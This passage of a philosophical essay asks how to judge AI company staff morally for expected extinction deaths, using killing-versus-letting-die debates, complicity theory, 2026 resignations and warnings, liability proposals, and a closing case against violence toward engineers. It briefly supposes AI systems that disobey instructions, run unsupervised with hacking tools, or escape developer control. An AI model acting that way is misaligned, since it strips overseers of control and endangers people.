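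A case from Frances Kamm supports the distinction, and in it the same number of people die whatever the bystander does. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could divert it onto a track where it would kill five others. The bystander clearly must not divert the trolley, though someone who counted only deaths would be indifferent.

James Rachels argued against the moral distinction between killing and letting die by comparing two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under water and leaves him to die. Smith seems no worse than Jones. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, also finds it hard to believe that how an agent is involved in an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself. If someone lets two people die because the only way to save them is to kill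 a third, the result is a net loss of one human life, with all the good it contains.

Quinn has a good reply to Rachels. He argues that the distinction affects how easily someone can justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police may enter your home for reasons that would not justify a neighbour's entry, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a neighbour's. Quinn thinks blame for violating a right depends "very much more on motive and expected harm" than on how easily other considerations can override the right.

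If Quinn is right, calling the contributor an enabler is a weak defence. The contributor's work has no benefits that count, so nothing could justify it by either standard. Quinn's emphasis on expected harm also gives some support to the argument from expected deaths. But motive matters too, and Quinn doesn't claim that blame increases in proportion to expected harm.

### When someone else makes the final choice

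Many people think that a later choice by someone else can relieve an earlier agent of responsibility for the result. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave a classic account of this in their book *Causation in the Law*. Gardner, in an essay with the same title, explains that they connected causes with abnormality. A fire needs oxygen, but we normally explain a fire by something unusual, such as a highly reactive chemical in the room. When we trace a harm back, we stop at the first new and independent cause. Suppose a burglary brings a police officer to a house, and the officer steals the owner's wallet while pretending to look for clues. The owner would still have the wallet without the burglary, but courts are unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for its loss.

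Free choice is the other main principle in Hart and Honoré's account. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that experimental psychology supports both principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal rule in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States is that a later human act breaks the causal chain only if the person acts voluntarily, without coercion and for reasons that the earlier agent didn't supply. The person must also be a responsible agent and highly culpable, which usually means intending the harm and sometimes means being reckless, but not merely negligent, about it.

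If a terrorist stole the contributor's work and deliberately used it to kill everyone, the rule would therefore protect the contributor from the charge of killing them. But it would give little protection if everyone on the project hoped nobody would die. A colleague who overlooks a fault is only negligent. An executive who releases the technology despite knowing the danger may be reckless, but acts partly for a reason the engineers supplied by building it. Gardner observes that people bear more responsibility for what they give others a *reason* to do than for what they give them an *opportunity* to do.

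Gardner also objects to Hart and Honoré that the officer's theft adds a cause, and it isn't obvious why that should stop the burglar's act from being a cause too. Gardner suggests that courts are partly deciding which risks the burglar should bear, and these don't include the risk that a police officer will turn out to be a thief.

A natural reply to anyone who blames the next person in the chain is that this person's choices don't excuse the contributor if they were foreseeable. In *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office*, a British case from 1970, young offenders on an outing to the seaside vandalized some yachts. Gardner uses the case to show that a government department can be liable when the offenders' behaviour is predictable. The contributor can likewise predict that colleagues will use the work, because that is what it is for, but considers it very unlikely that this will kill anyone.

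Contributing to a foreseeable death doesn't always make someone a killer, though. Gardner notes that a criminal court would normally treat the department as an accomplice at most, unless it had made the offenders its innocent instruments, for example by drugging them to make them aggressive. Someone who sets a spring-gun that shoots a visitor counts as having killed the visitor directly, even if the mechanism involves chance, like a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. A technology that kills because of a malfunction resembles the spring-gun. The case of a machine that makes its own decisions is less clear. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Fiona Woollard's view that what designers and users of machines count as doing depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

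If the probability of a death is the same, the expected deaths are the same, whether or not the death depends on someone else's choice. Leaving a gun where there is a 1% chance that a thief will use it to murder somebody carries 0.01 expected deaths. So does leaving it where there is a 1% chance that it will fall, go off and kill somebody. Treating the two risks alike is reasonable when deciding how urgently to lock the gun away. But anyone who thinks the thief's choice affects the owner's blame can't measure that blame by expected deaths alone.

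### Complicity

Other people's involvement can also make a participant more blameworthy than they would be for their own expected deaths alone. Christopher Kutz's influential theory of this, in *Complicity*, bases complicity on *participatory intentions*, which are intentions to do one's part in something a group does together. When one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, each intends the picnic as well as the purchase.

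In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer quotes Kutz's Complicity Principle, under which people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for what they do together, "independently of the actual difference" each person makes. Kutz's principle contradicts the control principle that critics of outcome luck rely on.

One of Kutz's examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike the company's aims but is complicit by continuing to work for it. In another, a pacifist called Miriam works in a university laboratory on a Defense Department project whose results will probably be used in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't separate her intentions from it.

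Pauer-Studer objects that some people can comfortably separate the two because they are good at deceiving themselves. She proposes asking instead whether someone's description of their job is coherent given the rules and aims of the institution. A basketball player can break a rule, but can't reject the rules altogether and still be a basketball player. Similarly, Miriam can't describe her profession without saying what the project is for. This test makes it harder to escape blame through self-deception, but doesn't show how much blame Miriam deserves.

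Lepora and Goodin come closer to a measure in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They define complicity as knowingly contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, whether or not one shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They say how blameworthy it is depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

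One aspect of a contribution's size is its *centrality*. To measure it, we list the ways in which the wrong might come about, weight them by their probabilities, and find the proportion in which the contribution is essential. If we treat the catastrophe as the wrong, the centrality of the engineer's contribution in the opening case is 1/100,000, and with a 10% probability of catastrophe,

10% × 8.2 billion × 1/100,000 = 8,200

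The expected deaths therefore reflect how bad the outcome is and how central the contribution is, but not the contributor's responsibility or any shared purpose. Lepora and Goodin say only that blame is a function of their four factors, not that the factors are multiplied together.

Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from full cooperation. People who commit a wrong together are *co-principals*, and each is fully responsible for its outcomes, according to their précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017). *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of a bank robbery, in which the lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals along with the people holding the guns. Its other examples of co-principals include consultants who customize a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. By this standard, an engineer who designs a central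 part of a dangerous technology might be a co-principal, while a caterer who knowingly feeds the team would be complicit at most.

If the project is wrong because it gambles with everyone's lives, it is wrong whether or not anyone dies. A co-principal then shares responsibility for a gamble with 820 million expected deaths, even if only 8,200 of them depend on that person, so the smaller figure may greatly understate the blame. Counting the deaths that depend on one person can also overstate the blame. If the project can't start without a building permit, all 820 million expected deaths depend on the clerk who approves it, but a clerk who doesn't know what the building is for may have done nothing blameworthy.

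### Ten thousand contributors

Suppose that 10,000 people jointly create a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. Their project has 820 million expected deaths. There are at least three figures one could give each of them:

| | Each person's figure | Total for 10,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal share of the total | 82,000 | 820 million |
| Own figure, if anyone could be replaced | near zero | near zero |
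| Own figure, if everyone is indispensable | 820 million | 8.2 trillion |

The bottom two rows give the expected deaths that depend on each person. If someone else would do the same work, as AI workers often say about their own jobs, almost none of the deaths depend on any one person. If losing any one person would make the project collapse, all of the deaths depend on each person, and adding up everyone's figures gives a thousand times the number of people alive.

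These individual figures can't be shares of a fixed amount of blame, because they don't add up to the project's 820 million. A person's figure can also change just because someone else leaves. Suppose the project needs 9,999 people, has 10,000 and can't recruit any more. Nobody is indispensable, so everyone's figure is zero. If one person resigns, the other 9,999 become indispensable and each of their figures jumps to 820 million, although they are doing the same work for the same reasons as before. It is hard to believe that a colleague's resignation could make them so much more blameworthy.

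Equal shares add up to the total, but executives could reduce their own blame by hiring more staff. If the managers hired another 10,000 people and split the same work among everyone, each person's share would fall to 41,000 deaths. Duties with a fixed risk threshold have a similar weakness.

There may be no fixed amount of blame to divide among the people who cause a death. Gardner discusses two hunters who independently and simultaneously shoot a third through the heart. The fact that both fired doesn't make each only half responsible. Common-law courts generally hold everyone who contributes substantially to causing a death fully responsible, however many others contributed. Gardner thinks lawyers are tempted to treat responsibility as limited because the damages owed to a victim are limited, but blame doesn't have to be. A hired killer contributes as much to the death as he would if he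 had acted on his own, and the person who hired him is also to blame.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, note that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contributions made no relevant difference to the outcome. But what would have happened otherwise still matters to these judgements. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, examine how replaceability, meaning how easily someone else could have taken a person's place, affects them.

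### A guide to choice

A consequentialist can reply that the individual figures are meant to guide choices, not to divide blame, so it doesn't matter whether they add up. Parfit defends this approach with two rescue missions. In both, 100 miners are trapped underground, and at least four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them.

To decide whether to join a rescue, you should compare how many people will live if you join with how many will live if you don't. In the first mission, four others are already available to save 100 miners, and you could go elsewhere and save ten people on your own. An equal share of the credit for joining would be 20 lives, but the miners will survive without you, so joining would only leave the ten to die. In the second mission, only three others are available, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. An equal share of the credit for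 joining is now 25 lives, but all 100 miners will die if you leave, so you should join. On this method, each of the four rescuers in the second mission counts as saving all 100 miners. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends the same method with a case in which ten people together save ten lives, yet each person's action makes a difference of two.

This is a convincing defence of using the figures to guide choices, and it explains why an engineer deciding whether to resign should ask what would happen afterwards. But it doesn't justify using the contributor's 8,200 expected deaths to measure blame. That requires a further premise, such as that people are to blame in proportion to the deaths they could expect to prevent by acting differently. Ignoring a stronger reason to stop is plausibly worse, other things being equal. But the shooter with a second gunman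 in reserve is still a mass murderer, despite being unable to expect to prevent any deaths by holding fire.

Even as a guide to choice, the figures can mislead people who consider only their own acts. Parfit imagines two people shooting him at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether he dies, so judging each act only by its own effects would imply that neither acted wrongly. Parfit therefore holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid including bystanders, he limits the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

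That limit doesn't always pick out one group. Parfit notes that if five people stand on the platform when four would be enough, there is no single smallest group that saves the miners. Similarly, if the project needs 9,999 people and has 10,000, any two could stop it by resigning together. There are about 50 million such pairs, and each person belongs to 9,999 of them. It is therefore hard to say which group prevents or causes the deaths, but nobody can escape responsibility just by pointing out that one resignation would change nothing.

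Parfit adds that even if you have done the best you could given what others did, you may not have done what you ought to have done. He thinks you should also have asked whether you belonged to a group that could have done better, and whether you could have persuaded it to. Suppose an engineer on the project is easy to replace but has a 1% chance of persuading everyone, including potential replacements, to stop. Resigning quietly would prevent almost no expected deaths, but trying to persuade the others would prevent 8.2 million.

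## Judging AI engineers

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post in full. The post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In his account, many OpenAI staff have not grasped what is at stake, while Anthropic staff understand it but keep racing because they expect nobody else to act responsibly.

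Two team leaders at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger replied to Coxon's post with his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had also publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast, hours before Coxon's post.

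*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days and that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. But it pointed out that such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab.

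The computer scientist Cal Newport reacted more angrily. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he took the statements as an admission that Anthropic's staff are building what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping. "Threatened" is the wrong word, since Hubinger and Marks were warning of a danger, not announcing an intention. But Newport also thinks the danger comes mainly from AI agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. He thinks the companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of projected revenue. If he is right, the burden of precaution in Hand's formula for negligence is small, and carrying on is much harder to justify.

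On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

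These statements are evidence about what developers know. Someone who publicly puts the risk at 10% can't later claim to have overlooked it. The statements are weaker evidence about what any particular engineer believes, because the people who speak out may be unusually worried. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%.

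### The charge of expected murder

A 10% risk of extinction means 820 million expected deaths, far more than any dictator has killed. Critics have therefore asked whether the heads of AI companies are more evil than Hitler, judged by the number of people they can be expected to murder. The accusation could apply even to an executive responsible for only part of the risk, since raising it by one percentage point adds 82 million expected deaths.

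One reply is that murder requires intent. An executive may believe that a careful company makes extinction less likely by getting ahead of careless ones, or may think extinction is unlikely anyway. In either case, the executive isn't trying to kill anybody. People who give this reply contrast the executive with a social media company that shows users an advertisement it believes is 90% likely to be a scam, without warning them. A warning would be easy to add, so leaving it out suggests the company accepts the fraud.

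The reply is right that the executives are not murderers, since nobody has died and nobody wants anyone to. But it doesn't show that their conduct is much better than murder. Malone didn't intend to kill his friend either, and a court still upheld his murder conviction. The contrast with the scam advertisement also helps AI executives less than it seems to. Several of them have warned the public, so they aren't hiding the danger, but a warning is most useful to people who can avoid the danger, and nobody can opt out of extinction the way a user can ignore an advertisement.

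Another reply is that the engineer's work may, in expectation, prevent more deaths than it causes. Everyone now alive will otherwise die, and advanced AI might find cures for disease and ageing. This reply drops the assumption that the engineer's work has no benefits. About 60 million people die each year, or nearly 7,000 an hour. If AI would eventually prevent all those deaths, an engineer who made that happen a little over an hour sooner would save about 8,200 people, enough to offset the expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

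The calculation depends on the very optimistic assumption that AI will end death. If it would, about 0.7% of the world's population would die for each year it was delayed. The uncomfortable implication is that someone who counted only the deaths of people now alive should accept up to a 0.7% risk of extinction to avoid a year's delay. Someone who took that risk every year for a century would have about an even chance of ending humanity. A defender can answer that the risk wouldn't be repeated, because it is over once the technology exists. Critics add that spending the money directly on medical research might save many of the same lives without the risk.

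The critics' main answer, though, is that nobody may kill people even to save as many or more. Suppose a machine has a 49% chance of killing you and a 51% chance of making you immortal. Using it on you without your permission would be a terrible crime, whatever the average result. Even if you would have agreed to the gamble, the decision was yours to make.

Defenders of the engineers respond that doctors give vaccines, which occasionally kill people, to children too young to consent. Governments also make decisions about pollution and safety that lead to some deaths, without waiting for unanimous agreement. Even the Allies in the Second World War did not think they had to avoid all civilian deaths.

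Vaccination is a good counterexample to an absolute ban on risking people's lives without their consent, but it is a poor model for building superintelligence. A vaccine normally makes each child safer, the risk is small and well measured, and parents and public health authorities share the decision. AI companies have decided by themselves to take their risk, which some of their staff put at 10% or more, and the people who estimate the benefits often stand to profit from them. Together, the examples suggest that it is sometimes acceptable to impose a risk of death without everyone's permission, but that expecting more benefit than harm by one's own calculation is not enough to justify it.

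### Taxis, elections and the first atomic bomb

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who sees a bridge starting to lift and asks you and your family whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström then considers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes but also far more harm, and nobody could reliably estimate how likely the harm was. Unlike the taxi driver, Altman had asked few or perhaps none of the 8 billion people at risk for permission.

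Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development, and puts his own at 2%. He thinks AI might protect humanity from other threats, which could make that risk worth taking. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all.

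Since giving everyone a veto would lead to moral gridlock, Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. That is a judgement about the companies' conduct, and one can accept it without comparing anyone to a mass murderer.

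Before the first test of an atomic bomb, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely. Three of them studied the problem more closely and agreed, but the last sentence of their report called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company wrote in its technical report that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but that the risks needed more research.

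The Trinity nuclear test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the people in charge didn't know that. If their evidence left a one-in-a-million chance that it would kill everyone, the test had about 2,300 expected deaths, given a world population of roughly 2.3 billion. Few people think those physicists did something comparable to killing 2,300 people. That may be because the comparison is mistaken, or because the harmless outcome has made us too lenient.

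Häggström's quotation is slightly less damning than it looks, since the report dates from 1946, a year after the test. The physicists had also investigated a specific danger and found good reasons to think it wasn't real. AI developers who put the risk at 10% have considered the danger and still think it is large. So even if the physicists acted reasonably, their example does little to excuse these developers.

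### Taking the job anyway

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying the risks of advanced AI, gave an unusually full defence of working for an AI company in November 2025. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains why he left a grant-making organization to help write the document that specifies how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. What makes the defence interesting is how much he concedes:

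- The technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future.
- Anthropic itself could cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and everyone who works there should face this.
- No private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everybody alive.
- The medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. The only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

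Carlsmith still thinks joining can be permissible. He argues that a leading AI company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most advanced models, setting good industry standards and providing credible evidence of danger. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the AI race, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also doubts that Anthropic will do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

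Carlsmith's case for joining the company doesn't depend on it doing more good than harm overall. An employee usually strengthens whatever an organization is already doing, but particular people can push it in a better direction. He knows safety researchers at companies he considers worse than Anthropic, and they seem to him to be doing good and violating no moral rule. He acknowledges that this is an intuition and doesn't try to settle the ethics in detail.

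Carlsmith also takes steps to avoid fooling himself. He negotiated the freedom to write about most topics without the company's approval, plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave, and says he will resign if he concludes that joining was a mistake.

One commenter on Carlsmith's post said it reads like a complete case against working at Anthropic and overlooks the option of opposing the company from outside, for example by campaigning for an international treaty. This isn't entirely fair, because Carlsmith supports international limits on AI development. But he thinks humanity also needs better safety methods, and that people inside the companies can help with both.

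A deeper objection to the argument that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway is that if it is wrong to gamble with everyone's life, it is still wrong when other gamblers are more reckless. Similarly, if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not join in with a slightly less reliable method, even if that would improve his chances of survival. Defenders of safety-minded companies prefer to compare them to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, but surgeons normally need the patient's consent, and the companies don't have humanity's consent.

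The murder case is most damaging to people whose own work makes the technology more powerful. Such an engineer adds to the danger directly and has to hope that the company will make up for it. Carlsmith's job is more like trying to talk the murderers out of killing, or at least unloading their guns. He may be wrong about how much his work will help, since he admits that most of the extinction risk may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that. But his defence is much stronger for someone in his position than for an engineer who only thinks that rival companies are worse.

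### Four people with the same expected deaths

Suppose four people work for the same AI company and, on the best available evidence, each one's work adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A real executive would probably add far more, but giving all four the same risk makes it easier to see what else matters.

| Person | Expected deaths from their work, by their own estimate | Closest familiar wrong |
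| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive who believes the risk of catastrophe is 10% | 8,200 | reckless endangerment |
| Engineer who believes the same | 8,200 | complicity in reckless endangerment |
| Engineer who sincerely thinks there is no risk | none | negligence or wilful ignorance, if careless about the evidence |
| Safety researcher who expects to lower the risk | fewer than none | none, if the expectation is reasonable |

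**The executive** consciously exposes everyone to a risk of death. Reckless endangerment fits this better than murder because it is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. The Model Penal Code treats it as a misdemeanour, but its drafters had ordinary dangers in mind, and a gamble with all human life could be far more serious than that label suggests. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. It calls a bridge with a 10% to 25% chance of killing even one person "closer to a homicide than to normal engineering practice".

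Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable, so the executive could argue that humanity would be in even more danger if the company stopped. An executive who has good evidence for this may not be reckless. But the same belief should lead the executive to support rules that would make every company stop. An executive who cites dangerous rivals as a reason to continue, and then lobbies against restraining those rivals, undermines that excuse.

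*If Anyone Builds It* also suggests that many executives don't believe their own warnings the way people believe in looking for traffic before crossing a street. This may explain their calm, but it is a poor excuse, because people who quote a 10% risk are aware of it even if they don't imagine what it would be like. A few people in AI may have a worse attitude than recklessness. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. These figures are one person's guesses, but anyone who would welcome extinction can't claim to hope that nobody dies, as the contributor can.

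**The engineer who shares the executive's belief** knowingly helps with the gamble but doesn't decide whether to take it. Complicity describes this best, unless the engineer's part is central enough to make them a co-principal. The usual excuse, that the work would happen anyway, fails because replaceable engineers are still taking part. Franz was likewise to blame for torturing the prisoner to death, even though Hans would have done the same. Many engineers could afford to leave, since *If Anyone Builds It* puts the pay of OpenAI's researchers at six or seven figures. According to Constantin, Coxon told Axios that he had resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

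**The engineer who thinks there is no risk** can't be reckless, but may be negligent. Newport gives reasons for doubting that systems based on language models can become superintelligent. An engineer who examined the evidence and reached a similar conclusion might be mistaken without being careless. An engineer who has never looked into the question is harder to excuse, now that their own managers talk about extinction. Being certain that the risk is zero also takes more justification than thinking it is low.

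Some defenders of AI staff accept that many of them are fairly accused of negligence or wilful ignorance, but deny that this makes them evil. They think working for an AI company shows less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even if it could do more harm. Critics find this absurd, since tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. But a tobacco executive can't reasonably doubt the deaths from tobacco, which are certain and well documented, so an AI engineer can have a better excuse even if their work carries more expected deaths.

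The defenders add that most people would also fail to question a well-paid and exciting job. The critics reply that most people don't seek out work with so much power over others, and that those who do have a special duty to be careful. Both points have some merit, because a common failing is weak evidence of a wicked character but can still be serious in someone whose job makes it dangerous. People who helped to elect a politician they wrongly believed was honest should help to repair the damage. Nobody could do so after an extinction, so the engineer's responsibility is to find out beforehand whether the work could cause one.

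The safety researcher is trying to save lives, but this case assumes the evidence suggests that the work will add to the risk, perhaps by helping the company release powerful models sooner. If the researcher could reasonably have read the evidence differently, the work doesn't match any familiar kind of wrongdoing, and the nearest comparison is a doctor whose treatment unexpectedly does harm. A researcher who believes in the work only because the job is attractive is again open to the charge of negligence. Carlsmith adds that the presence of safety researchers can make people trust a company more than they should. A researcher can reduce this effect by saying publicly, as Carlsmith did, what they think is wrong with their employer.

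### What people can do about it

The number of expected deaths is much more useful for deciding whether to stop a dangerous project than for deciding whether to blame an engineer. A danger can be worth averting even if nobody is to blame for it, as with an asteroid.

Criticism is fairest when it concerns something a person has done, such as breaking a safety commitment, opposing sensible rules or saying one thing in public and another in private. Calling all AI staff mass murderers treats reckless executives and conscientious safety researchers alike. It could also discourage honesty. If Hubinger and Marks attract more blame than colleagues who keep quiet, other employees will keep their estimates to themselves, and the public will know less about the danger.

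*Refusing to take part* requires less certainty than condemning others, because people can decline work they think is wrong without proving that everyone who accepts it is wicked. One resignation may change little if the company can find a replacement. Coxon asked other researchers to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that "it's happening anyway". In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI development, Nolan reports. People who don't work in AI can refuse too. Newport approves of the AI critic Gary Marcus's call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

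Regulation addresses the problem that no company wants to stop alone. Häggström calls for strict rules in the United States, followed by binding international agreements. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation in June 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also favoured rules that would slow down every company. Regulators can also limit a project's total risk, even when each of its thousands of individual contributions looks negligible.

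ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported on 12 November that a coalition of advocacy groups had sued five leading AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), published the next day, the plaintiffs want a San Francisco judge to freeze development of the most advanced models under California's Unfair Competition Law, and their complaint quotes the executives' own warnings. No court had ruled on the allegations by then. Unlike a murder prosecution, a request to halt a dangerous activity can be made before anyone dies.

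*Liability* is more difficult, because ordinary damages compensate people for harm that has already happened, and nobody could sue after human extinction. To get round this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should make the company pay punitive damages for the catastrophic risk as well as compensation for the actual harm.

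Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage, and one in every 1,000 such incidents would instead cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. No company could pay for the catastrophe afterwards. But if courts added $1 billion in punitive damages to each lesser incident, companies would in effect pay for the catastrophe in advance and have a reason to prevent it. For an incident that revealed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the extra damages would be $82 billion, with each life valued at $10 million.

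Weil's proposal puts a price on the risk of deaths without treating expected deaths as killings. But courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a company would pay nothing in advance for a catastrophe that no smaller incident preceded. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The $1 billion in the example is 100 times the compensation. Adopting the proposal in full would therefore require substantial changes to the law.

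### Why the number gives no right to use force

Even if the figure of 8,200 expected deaths were exactly right, it would not show that violence against AI engineers is legitimate self-defence. Someone who thinks the contributor is morally equivalent to the shooter might conclude that it is, because people may use force to stop the shooter, and a person facing the 49% death machine may use force against whoever is pointing it.

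Defensive force is justified only against people who are liable to it because they are responsible for a sufficiently serious threat. The shooter is about to kill people, while an engineer adds a one-in-a-million risk that can lead to deaths only through the later actions of many others. If expected deaths were enough to make someone liable, it would also be justified to attack the yacht buyer, who could have saved 8,200 lives with the same money, or the clerk who approved the project's building permit. Working for a particular company doesn't make anyone liable either, as the safety researcher's case shows.

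Force also has to be necessary. Workers can refuse to take part, voters and legislators can demand regulation, and plaintiffs can sue. These methods are slow and may fail, but they are available, and no engineer's work is about to kill everyone.

Violence would also be ineffective. Stopping someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeper ends the danger, but hurting one engineer would leave the company, its competitors and its technology in place, and someone else could take over the work. Such violence would probably make companies more secretive and discredit the people warning about the risk.

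The real probability is also uncertain. Experts disagree widely about the total risk, and it is even harder to know how much, if anything, one person's work adds to it. If people were allowed to use force whenever their own estimates seemed to justify it, those who think AI will save billions of lives could attack the people trying to delay it, and those who believe vaccines are deadly could attack doctors. An attack on an engineer would be an ordinary assault or murder, and it would injure or kill an actual person for a reduction in risk that nobody could verify.
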